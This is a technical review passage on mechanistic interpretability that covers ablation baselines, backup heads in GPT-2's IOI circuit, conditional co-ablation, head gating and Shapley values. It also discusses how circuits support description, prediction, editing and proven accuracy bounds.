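Ablating almost any nine heads affects a model, so the damage from ablating a chosen group needs a baseline. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) grouped heads whose attention tends to be sharply focused on the same inputs, then ablated each group and compared the damage with that from ablating five random sets of the same size.

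One group in Pythia 1B consists of nine heads in the first four layers. These are the results on 2,000 examples of natural text:

| | Prediction error | Accuracy | Logit of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 5.955 | 27.9% | 12.19 |
| Nine heads ablated | 6.005 | 21.1% | 9.19 |
| Distance from the random sets, in standard deviations | 1.95 | 9.9 | 52.5 |

The prediction error barely changes, but the correct token's logit falls by 3. Xu concludes that the heads are important for this computation and that later parts of the model make up for most of the loss.

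The numbers have a simpler explanation. On each example, the prediction error is

$$\log \sum_k e^{z_k} - z_{\text{right}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$. If $z_{\text{right}}$ falls by 3.00 on average and the error rises by only 0.05, the first term must have fallen by 2.95. Most of the drop is therefore a shift that the right token shares with its competitors, and a shared shift doesn't change any probabilities. This is the problem that the logit difference avoids.

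The fall in accuracy shows that the group matters, but the disagreement between the two measures is not evidence of redundancy. To show redundancy, one would have to ablate the later components that supposedly compensate.

The standard deviations should also be interpreted cautiously, because each comes from only five random sets. In OLMo 1B, ablating a ten-head group raised the error by 1.44, which was 36 standard deviations from the random sets. Ablating a five-head group on a different task raised it by 1.85, but this was only 1.8 standard deviations, because the random sets varied much more. The random sets should also come from the same layers as the group. Xu's standard procedure draws them from the whole model, which makes them a poor comparison for a group of nine heads in the first four layers.

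### When an ablation changes nothing

In a 2026 study of a model of single-cell biology, ablating a chosen set of heads changed nothing. The heads could be either irrelevant or redundant, and repeating the ablation on more data wouldn't show which.

Xu's five-head group in OLMo 1B shows how a null result could mislead. All five heads are in the first layer, which has 16. Ablating all 16 raised the error by 1.78, no more than ablating the five alone, and Xu concludes that the other eleven contribute almost nothing or are redundant with the five. But ablating random sets of five from those eleven, with the original five still working, raised the error by 0.60 on average, so at least some of the eleven matter in the intact model. Ablating them along with the original five probably adds no error because performance is already so poor that it can't get much worse.

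A null result is more informative if the researcher has shown that the same test can detect a drop in performance. That means removing the heads' most likely substitutes, checking that the model still performs the task well enough to get worse, and then ablating the heads again.

### Measuring each prompt separately

Averaging the absolute value of a head's effect, or checking its effect on each prompt against the tolerance, catches effects that cancel in an ordinary average. Neither method needs extra runs, because the ordinary average is already calculated from per-prompt results.

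According to Gong and colleagues, attribution patching normally averages the size of its estimate on each example, while a related method that averages gradients along a path adds up the signed estimates before taking the size. The second method can therefore give a low score to a head whose effects are large but cancel out.

Averaging the absolute sizes of a head's effects can make random variation look like a real contribution, because positive and negative effects no longer cancel. For example, if the effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, their average absolute size is about 0.016. A researcher should therefore compare the result with the same measurement on randomly chosen heads.

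### Averaging over all sets: Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. For heads, imagine ablating every head in the model one after another in random order. A head's Shapley value is the average loss at the moment of its own ablation, over all possible orders. In terms of the interactions $I(T)$, it is

$$\phi_u = \sum_{T \ni u} \frac{I(T)}{|T|}$$

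so the members of each set share their interaction equally. Gong and colleagues cite *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) as an example of averaging over many sets in this way.

In the invented cases, ten heads that each add 0.1 have Shapley values of 0.1 each. Two heads that can replace one another have values of 0.5 each, because in half the removal orders the other head has already been removed. Three interchangeable heads have values of a third each, and an irrelevant head has a value of 0. A head whose Shapley value exceeds the tolerance can't be negligible, because at least one of the effects in the average must exceed it too.

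A small Shapley value doesn't show that heads are negligible, because large effects of opposite sign can cancel. Take the 118 omitted IOI heads as one player and the circuit as the other. Ablating the omitted heads lowers performance by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated. The group's Shapley value is the average of 1.44 and −1.08, or 0.18.

Shapley values also give weight to badly damaged models. Suppose two interchangeable heads both need a signal from a head in an earlier layer. Removing one of the two then matters only if the other has already been removed and the earlier-layer head is still present. This happens in one of the six possible removal orders, so each of the two gets about 0.17 instead of 0.5.

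Exact Shapley values can't feasibly be computed for the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, but researchers can estimate them by ablating the heads in random orders. Each order takes 144 ablations and gives one measurement per head, so a thousand orders would take 144,000 ablations, each averaged over a set of prompts.

### Conditional co-ablation

A researcher who already suspects which heads have backups doesn't need to average over every set. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, removes one chosen set $S$ and ranks the remaining heads by how much their effect grows. Their propositions show that this growth can reveal a backup that looks irrelevant in the intact model.

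They measure a head's effect on all the model's predictions, so the method doesn't need to know the right answer. If an ablation changes the logit of token $k$ by $v_k$, and $p_k$ is the token's original probability, the size of the effect is

$$\mathcal{E} = \text{average over prompts of } \sum_k p_k\,(v_k - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_k p_k v_k$$

Subtracting $\bar v$ removes any shift shared by all the tokens, such as the one that distorted the comparison in Pythia 1B. Squaring prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling across prompts. If only two names had any probability, $p$ and $1-p$, and the ablation changed their logit difference by $\delta$, the size would be $p(1-p)\delta^2$.

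The score of head $u$ is then

$$\mathcal{E}(u \text{ after removing } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ in the intact model})$$

For IOI, $S$ is the three name movers. Zero-ablating them lowers the average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Gong and colleagues ranked the other 141 heads on 96 prompts and checked where the eight documented backups fell in the ranking. They report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head.

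| Score | Measured in | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating each head alone | Intact model | 0.603 |
| GradDrop, the best intact-model score in the comparison | Intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablating each head | Model without name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in the ablation effect | Both | 0.941 |
| Growth in the GradDrop score | Both | 0.938 |
| Ratio of the two ablation effects | Both | 0.984 |

Removing the name movers helps reveal backup heads, but most of the improvement comes from subtracting each head's effect in the intact model from its effect after the removal. Without the subtraction, heads that matter in both cases rank above the backups. The comparison also works when effects are estimated with gradients, so making it matters more than exactly how the effects are measured.

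An AUC of 0.94 still leaves errors near the top of the ranking. The top eight heads include four of the eight documented backups, and the top twenty include about six. Ranking by the ratio of the two effects puts all eight in the top twenty, although the difference between the two rankings is not statistically clear. The difference score may do worse because squaring gives more weight to increases in heads that were already strong. Growth from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to the squared effect, while growth from 1.0 to 1.1 adds 0.21. Gong and colleagues keep the difference as their main score because it has an exact interpretation in terms of interactions, and because a ratio is unstable when the first effect is close to zero.

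#### Does it matter which heads are removed first?

Any ablation disturbs the model, so the backups might respond to damage in general. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in the damage caused by removing them and in the resulting change in the output. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of only 0.40.

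Removing other parts of the real circuit did not work well either. The AUC was 0.69 with the S-inhibition heads removed and 0.36 with the induction heads removed, probably because the backups depend on signals from those heads.

The method works better with a first set that is too small than with one that is too large. Removing a single name mover already gives an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowers it to 0.74.

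Rescaling by the normalisation step doesn't explain the result. When Gong and colleagues held every normalisation scale at its intact value, the backups kept about 80% of their growth, the other heads' average growth became negative, and the AUC rose to 0.983.

Circularity remains a concern because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the same name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set using only the intact model. They looked for heads that attend to "Mary" from the final token, copy names and have a small direct effect. The five heads that met these criteria were three documented backups plus 11.1 and 11.6, which are both outside the published circuit. Conditional co-ablation identified these five with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for ablating each head alone.

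#### The freezing test

Growth shows that a head matters more after $S$ is removed, but the head may be writing the same vector as before. The freezing test checks whether a change in its output is responsible for the repair. The researcher removes $S$, then fixes a set of heads $X$ at the outputs they had in the intact model. With $m$ for the logit difference, the repair carried by $X$ is

$$m(S \text{ ablated}) - m(S \text{ ablated},\ X \text{ frozen})$$

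Freezing has no effect on an irrelevant head or on one that contributes a small, constant amount. Backup heads 9.0 and 9.7 must score zero because their outputs can't change, while a head that takes over scores above zero.

Freezing the eight documented backups caused a loss of 0.57 logits, and freezing the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation caused a loss of 0.90. Freezing the eight heads with the largest effects in the damaged model alone caused a loss of only 0.03. Random sets averaged 0.27, though with a standard deviation of 0.37. The heads with the most growth, including some not on the published list, therefore account for much of the repair.

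A high freezing score doesn't prove that a head is a backup. Freezing a head that normally opposes the answer restores its full opposition, which also lowers the model's task score. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by the change in their direct effect, the top eight often included negative name mover 10.7, and freezing those eight lowered the task score by 1.62.

Direct effects suggest that this kind of relief is a large part of the repair. Removing the name movers raises the combined direct effect of the backups from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11, and that of the other 133 heads from −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of 1.16. Researchers need the sign of each head's effect in the intact model, as well as its freezing score, to separate the two kinds of head.

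#### Completing the circuit

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the new heads make a circuit more complete. They measured how much removing the name movers lowers the score in the full model and in the circuit, and used the difference between the two drops as the circuit's incompleteness. This corresponds to testing completeness with only one set $K$, and it compares drops in score instead of the scores themselves.

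| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.47 |
| With eight random heads added | 0.50 |
| With the top eight by growth | 0.24 |
| With the top eight by effect in the damaged model alone | 0.18 |
| Published circuit | 0.30 |

The heads chosen by growth halve the gap. Those chosen by the simpler score narrow it further, even though the top eight include only one documented backup head and contribute almost none of the repair. A circuit can therefore respond to one ablation much as the full model does without containing the heads that compensate for it.

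For stronger evidence, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with each set of eight heads, then compared the logit difference with the one they got by removing the name movers and the documented backups. The gap averaged 0.99 logits for the heads chosen by growth, 1.24 for random heads and 1.71 for heads chosen by the simpler score. They describe the 0.99 result as a close match. It is the smallest gap in their comparison, but it is still large beside the 1.30 logits that the model loses when the name movers and documented backups are removed.

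#### Limits of the method

The researcher has to choose which set of heads to remove first, and finding the right set is a separate problem. Backups for any other set will not show up. Backups have been documented only for IOI in GPT-2 small, so the main result is based on eight heads in one model.

For other cases, Gong and colleagues froze heads one at a time to measure how much repair each carries, then checked whether the growth scores ranked the heads in the same order. They tested four groups of removed heads, each on three kinds of prompt. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.20 for the name movers and 0.03 for the duplicate-token heads.

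They also applied the method to induction in eight other models. They removed the four strongest induction heads plus ten more, chosen either by growth or at random. Removing the heads chosen by growth did more damage in all eight models. Averaged over model families, it did 6.7 times as much damage as removing random ones, but removing the top ten by GradDrop in the intact model did 6.9 times as much. So far, there is little evidence outside IOI that conditioning works better than a good ordinary score.

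The method at least needs little compute. It takes two ablations per candidate and one for the first set, for a total of 283 on IOI. Testing every candidate with each name mover separately takes 567 ablations and gave a slightly lower AUC of 0.927. Gong and colleagues needed about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for Llama 3.1 8B on one graphics processor.

### Learning a gate for every head

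Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, describe a method that needs no first set. It multiplies each head's output by a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1, so a gate of 0 is a zero ablation. The model's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts all the gates together to minimise

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \log\frac{G_h}{1-G_h}$$

The first term is the prediction error on the task. The second term pushes gates towards 1 if $\lambda$ is positive and towards 0 if $\lambda$ is negative. Nam and colleagues limit the size of the second term so that it doesn't dominate.

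The method first fits the gates with $\lambda = 0$, then continues from there twice, once with positive $\lambda$ and once with negative $\lambda$. An irrelevant head doesn't affect the error, so its gate moves in whichever direction the $\lambda$ term pushes it.

| Role | Gate when pushed towards 1 | Gate when pushed towards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High |
| Interfering | Low | Low |
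| Irrelevant | High | Low |

When this method pushes gates towards 0, it may keep only one of two interchangeable heads, as a learned mask may. The kept head then looks facilitating and the other irrelevant, and the labels may swap in the next run. Nam and colleagues therefore fitted the gates ten times for each task, on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

In a typical fit for a set of syntax tasks, 63% of heads were labelled irrelevant and about 26% facilitating. For mathematics problems, 39% were irrelevant and 53% facilitating. The labels varied a lot between fits. Across the three kinds of task, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one of the ten fits. For syntax, about 70% of heads were facilitating at least once, but only around 1% were facilitating every time.

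Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several small circuits for the same task, with little overlap, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. Some of the variation between fits may be chance, because a head with a tiny effect can easily change label. But the choice of heads is not entirely random. If each fit had picked 26% of heads at random, about 95% of all heads would have been labelled facilitating at least once in ten fits, and practically none in all ten.

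The most useful result for deciding which heads to drop is the highest facilitation score each head reaches in any fit. Nam and colleagues use this maximum when comparing their results with heads identified by other methods, because a single fit may produce a circuit that doesn't include a given head. A head that looks irrelevant in every fit is a better candidate to drop than one that looks irrelevant in a single fit, though ten fits can still miss a rarely used substitute. The method takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters, but it doesn't identify which heads can replace which others.

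### A procedure, worked on IOI

The cheap tests can remove most of the uncertainty before the expensive ones begin.

1. **Fix the question.** Choose the behaviour, the prompts, the replacement for ablated outputs and a tolerance. For IOI, prompts with three unrelated names are a better source of replacements than prompts that swap the two names.
2. **Score every head alone, on each prompt.** Use both noising and denoising, and keep any head that exceeds the tolerance in either direction. This step catches the name movers, S-inhibition heads and negative name movers. It takes 144 ablations of each kind.
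3. **Ablate the remaining heads together.** Compare the joint loss with the sum of the separate losses and with random sets from the same layers. If the loss is too large, use random halves to find which heads are responsible. The 118 heads omitted from the IOI circuit fail this step as a group.
4. **Remove a group of main heads and score the rest again.** Begin with heads that share a role, such as the name movers, and hold the normalisation scale fixed. Add any backups to the removed group and repeat. Then restore everything and do the same for another group, such as the induction heads.
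5. **Freeze the heads whose effects grew.** This separates heads that respond to the loss from heads that contribute the same amount throughout.
6. **Try to break the finished circuit.** Remove the same heads from the circuit and the full model, including mixed sets chosen to make the two differ. The published IOI circuit fails at this step.

The next table gives the results to expect for each kind of head when the removed group is the name movers.

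| Kind of head | Ablated alone | Effect after the name movers go | Frozen after the name movers go | IOI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | None established |
| Small, steady contributor | Small loss | About the same | 0 | Probably 9.0 |
| Backup | About 0 or a small loss | Larger loss | Score falls | 10.6 |
| Head that opposes the answer | Score rises | Smaller rise, or a loss | Score falls | 10.7 |
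| One of several heads sharing an earlier step | Small to large loss | Depends on the later heads that remain | 0 | 3.0 |

Heads 9.0 and 10.6 both have small effects in the intact model, but they differ most sharply when the name movers are removed. The vector that head 9.0 writes can't change, whereas the direct effect of head 10.6 rises from 0.07 to 0.21. A random comparison head's direct effect stays near 0.01. For head 3.0, the useful test is removing the other duplicate-token heads. It then accounts for 0.45 of the remaining 1.05 logits.

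No row has a unique result in every column, and a negligible head gives the same results as a backup for a group of heads that nobody has removed. A head that passes every step is therefore best described as "negligible at this tolerance in the tests we ran". On IOI, at least two omitted heads, 11.1 and 11.6, don't qualify for that label yet. Both attend to the right name, copy it, and belong to the five-head reference set. With the name movers removed, freezing that set caused a loss of 0.51 logits, compared with 0.13 for similar heads from the same layers.

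## For which uses of a circuit do the omitted heads matter?

The IOI circuit omits heads 11.1 and 11.6, and whether that matters depends on how the circuit is used. A researcher can probably leave them out when explaining how GPT-2 small arrives at "Mary", but not when trying to stop the model from doing so. Circuits have four main uses, and each places a different requirement on the omitted heads.

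| Use | What has to be true of the omitted heads |
|---|---|
| Describing the main algorithm | While the circuit works, removing them all barely changes the average score |
| Predicting behaviour on new prompts | The same holds on each new prompt, including kinds that nobody has tested |
| Editing or removing a behaviour | They can't produce the behaviour once the circuit is gone |
| Guaranteeing a bound on behaviour | Their joint effect stays within a proven limit on every input the guarantee covers |

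### Describing the main algorithm

An explanation is useful partly because it is shorter than what it explains. A record of what all 144 heads do on every prompt would leave nothing out, but we can already get that from the model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) counts both accuracy and simplicity among the virtues of an explanation. On that view, a much simpler account can be worth a small loss of accuracy. Adding dozens of heads with small contributions to the IOI circuit would probably not change the explanation that the model finds the repeated name and outputs the other one.

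This argument doesn't cover claims that something is absent from the model. The name movers do copy "Mary" to the output, but the discovery of backup heads showed that they aren't the only heads that can. A good average score for the circuit supports the claim that the name movers copy "Mary", but not the claim that only they can.

A description of a circuit also has to state what values the omitted parts were given during the test. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models to concentrate a behaviour in a smaller circuit, sets every excluded connection to its value on a corrupted prompt. When those connections were set to average values instead, docstring circuits from Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one from Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The paper doesn't claim that its circuits work when all other activity is set to zero.

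### Predicting behaviour on new prompts

A small circuit can be enough to predict something new. Gao and colleagues used a circuit from a sparse model to predict that long lists would cause errors, and ordinary models made the same errors. But heads that seem inactive on one kind of prompt may be active on another, as the backup name movers are on general text.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested how far a circuit carries over from one prompt to the next. They ran five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, on six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and easy and hard sets of school science questions.

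For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every head and MLP and kept the top 10%. The task circuit consists of the parts that made the top 10% on at least half the prompts. They measured consistency, which is the share of a prompt's top parts that the task circuit contains, and the specificity gap, which is how much more accuracy a task loses from zero-ablating its own circuit than from zero-ablating another task's. They repeated this with single MLP neurons as the parts, and with both attribution patching with averaged gradients and RelP, which changes the rules for passing credit backwards through the model.

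| Parts | Scoring method | Median consistency | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | Averaged gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | Averaged gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Even in circuits of heads and MLPs, about one in nine of the most influential parts on a given prompt is typically outside the task circuit. If the circuit includes only parts that make the top 10% on every prompt, average consistency under averaged gradients falls to 38.5%. A task circuit can therefore omit a head because it matters on only some prompts, even if it matters a lot on those.

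The MLPs also partly explain the high consistency figures. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLPs, so its top 10% is 24 parts, and with averaged gradients at least 20 of these are MLPs on the average prompt. Consistency in that model therefore mostly reflects MLPs outranking heads whatever the prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B, heads make up 42 to 53 of the top 70 parts.

The MLPs may also explain why the circuits are so unspecific, since removing most of a model's MLPs would damage performance on almost any task. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits share 17 parts, 14 of which are MLPs. The other three are heads. One mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attend to relevant words in several tasks.

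To look for parts that belong to one task, Li and Subramani split each pair of their strictest circuits into shared and exclusive parts and ablated these separately. Ablating the shared parts did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the exclusive parts of the addition circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks. For the other circuits, ablating the exclusive parts harmed other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task. For IOI, logic and the colour questions, it did little more harm than ablating random parts. Li and Subramani suggest that these parts are either noise or relevant but unable to support the task alone. The parts could also be redundant, but this test can't detect that because it leaves their possible substitutes working.

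The results changed somewhat as circuit size varied from 1% to 30% of the parts. At 1%, the addition circuit was specific to addition in most models. At 5% and above, ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs usually did about as much damage as ablating another task's circuit, with some exceptions in the Gemma models. For neuron circuits, the difference in damage shrank from 29.4 points at 10% to 18.1 at 30% with averaged gradients, and from 26.8 to 14.8 with RelP. Lowering the cut-off to include small contributors can therefore also add parts that the model uses for everything.

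The scoring method affects which parts a circuit includes more than the task does. Circuits found with averaged gradients for two different tasks share 56% of their combined parts on average, but the circuits that the two methods find for the same task share only 23%. Someone who plans to predict behaviour from a circuit should test it on new prompts, because a head may be absent due to the method that selected the circuit.

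Consistency can also change during training. In early versions of OLMo-2-1B, the parts that recurred on at least 95% of prompts made up 44–67% of a prompt's top parts, depending on the task. For most of the main training run after that, they made up 26% or less.

### Editing or removing a behaviour

Removing a behaviour requires disabling everything that can produce it. On IOI, ablating only the name movers fails because later heads make up for most of the loss. Ablating the whole circuit works much better. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* notes that self-repair also undermines tests of unlearning, which check whether a model has really lost some knowledge or ability.

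One of Li and Subramani's edits, zero-ablating the neurons in the IOI task circuit, failed to change the models' accuracy on 200 new prompts. They counted an answer as correct if the right name was the most probable next token. In Gemma 2 2B, this circuit has about 1,800 of the model's 239,616 neurons, whereas the top 10% for a single prompt has about 24,000.

They found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B with features extracted by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features. Removing the 256 features that recurred on at least half of the IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%. But removing each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, which makes the name at least about 160,000 times less probable.

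Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. The name-selecting features were therefore omitted because they didn't recur, not because their effects were small. The sizes of the two sets may explain part of the difference, since a single prompt's top 10% contains roughly 1,100 to 3,100 features, depending on the task. Accuracy can also stay at 100% while the model's preference for the right name weakens, so the edit may have had some effect.

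On other tasks, the edits mostly worked. Removing a task's own neurons or features in Gemma 2 2B eliminated all accuracy on addition and 55–72% of it on the three multiple-choice tasks. Guessing may account for much of the remaining multiple-choice accuracy. Choosing at random among four answers gives 25%, and on the colour questions, where the intact model scores 100%, a loss in that range leaves 28–45%. However, the edits were not specific to the targeted task, since removing another task's circuit still lowered accuracy on these four tasks by 26–31% of its original value.

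Li and Subramani warn that changing particular weight matrices to edit one fact may affect other behaviours that use the same matrices. Whole heads and MLPs are even less selective targets, since removing a task's circuit harms other tasks about as much as the task itself. Li and Subramani think their concern about weight edits applies less to methods that change one direction in the model's activations.

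An edit can succeed even if most of the edges it cuts look unimportant individually. In *Circuit Condensation*, only 15% of the edges in the median IOI circuit mattered when cut alone. Cutting all the circuit's edges lowered median accuracy to 0.52, compared with 0.98 after cutting the same number of random edges. If the model only has to choose between two names, 0.52 is close to guessing and the behaviour is gone, but if it has to pick the name from its whole vocabulary, it still succeeds about half the time.

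*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traced how four models represent whether something is alive and found no backup circuits. For each model, the study took the smallest circuit with an average faithfulness of at least 0.85, removed its edges from the graph, and searched the remaining edges for a replacement. The new circuits had a faithfulness near zero in all four models, and removing only the 20 most necessary edges gave the same result.

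This is good evidence against a second compact circuit that the same search could have found. It is weaker evidence against a backup that is spread over many edges or activates only after the damage, because the search used attribution patching with averaged gradients. If its scores came from the intact model, a dormant backup would have scored zero. A more direct test of an edit is to remove the circuit from the model and measure the behaviour on a wide range of prompts.

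### Guaranteeing a bound on behaviour

A guarantee has to hold on untested inputs, so measuring an average effect isn't enough. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of a small transformer to prove a lower bound on its accuracy.

The model has one layer with one attention head and no MLP. It reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. The 151 trained copies averaged 99.92% accuracy. The head finds the largest number by attending much more to larger numbers and copying what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

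To get from this explanation to a guarantee, they wrote programs that read the model's weights and calculate a number, $C(M)$. They then proved that

$$\text{accuracy}(M) \ge C(M)$$

for every model $M$ with this architecture, whatever its weights. Running the program on a trained model completes the proof. The explanation indicates which calculations the program can simplify. Everything it doesn't explain gets the value that would hurt the model most, which Gross and colleagues call "pessimal ablation". An ordinary ablation asks what happens with a typical replacement, whereas this one asks what the worst replacement could do.

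The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs and needs no explanation of how the model works. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation but guarantee less.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also bound parts of the model separately | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
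| The same, without grouping terms that offset each other | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

Compression works well in the second row, making the proof about four million times shorter while lowering the guaranteed accuracy by less than five points. This is possible because Gross and colleagues proved that if a model is right on the relevant simpler sequences, it is also right on the full one.

The last two rows show how separate worst cases add up. Suppose one part of a model adds $k$ to a score, another subtracts $k$, and $k$ varies from 0 to 10 with the input. The sum is always 0. A proof that bounds each part separately has to add the lowest value of the first, 0, to the lowest value of the second, −10, although no input produces both. Gross and colleagues reduced this error by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the worst cases. Without that step, the guarantee fell by half.

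Parts that contribute almost nothing can make a bound very weak in the same way. The model has a direct path from the last number to the output that bypasses the head and has little influence on the answer. One proof replaced this path with a simpler approximation and limited the size of the remainder. With a careful limit, the guarantee was 63.3%. A cruder limit used only the remainder's largest singular value, which is the most that a matrix can stretch any input. With that limit, the guarantee was 0.0003%, or fewer than 60 of the 16.8 million inputs.

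The head's attention scores have the same problem. They come from a product of four matrices, which Gross and colleagues split into simple patterns and an unexplained remainder. For one model, they compared three values for the largest change the remainder can make to the difference between two numbers' attention scores.

| Method | Largest change in the difference |
|---|---|
| Calculate the remainder in full | 1.85 |
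| Limit it by its largest singular value | 10.7 |
| Limit each of the four matrices separately and multiply | about 43 |

In the same units, neighbouring numbers differ by about 7. The real error is therefore too small to make the head attend more to 62 than to 63, but the weakest limit can't rule out that it attends more to 58 than to 63. Multiplying the four limits assumes that each matrix's output lies exactly in the direction that the next matrix stretches most. Gross and colleagues still call a limit of 43 usable, but some of the approximations that take less computation left no useful guarantee. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why small errors don't build up.

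All this happened in a model with a single head. In a circuit with many omitted heads, the $k\varepsilon$ limit adds up their worst effects, and later layers can then amplify the total. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) writes the build-up over layers as

$$\varepsilon_\ell \le K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \delta_\ell$$

where $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the limit on the error after layer $\ell$, $K_\ell$ is the most that the layer can amplify an existing error, and $\delta_\ell$ is the new error it adds. If every layer adds 0.01 and can double what came before, the limit after 12 layers is about 41, although the new errors add up to only 0.12.

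### Progress since the first proofs

Gross and colleagues had to write their proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a way to construct such proofs from a crosscoder, a separate network that represents activations in many layers with one shared set of features. The method gives a meaningful bound within a single MLP layer but not for a full model. The paper also reports that follow-up work on networks trained on group operations got tighter bounds from a more detailed explanation, without a longer proof.

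An explanation can be trained to have fewer error terms. The proof is simplest if a single feature dominates each neuron's input, and the other features' contributions count as error. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the dominant feature normally supplied 30% of the input. A training penalty on the other features raised this to 80%, while the crosscoder's reconstruction error grew by about 20%.

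With a weaker penalty, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron preserved 63% of what the full reconstruction achieved in the layer tested, compared with 10% without a penalty. The small terms had become safer to drop because training had moved their contributions elsewhere. But the stronger penalty halved how much of the model's performance the full reconstruction preserved in that layer.

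Other methods give weaker guarantees but can work with other kinds of model. Hadad and colleagues use tools for verifying neural networks to certify a vision circuit over a continuous range of inputs and replacement values. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies statements about a transformer's attention, such as which tokens receive the most, that hold for all small changes to one input. Neither kind of certificate covers every prompt on which an omitted head might become active.

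Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with guarantees about typical cases. This would allow a much tighter bound than the $k\varepsilon$ limit for the omitted IOI heads, but only if their effects were independent, which they aren't when heads compensate for one another.
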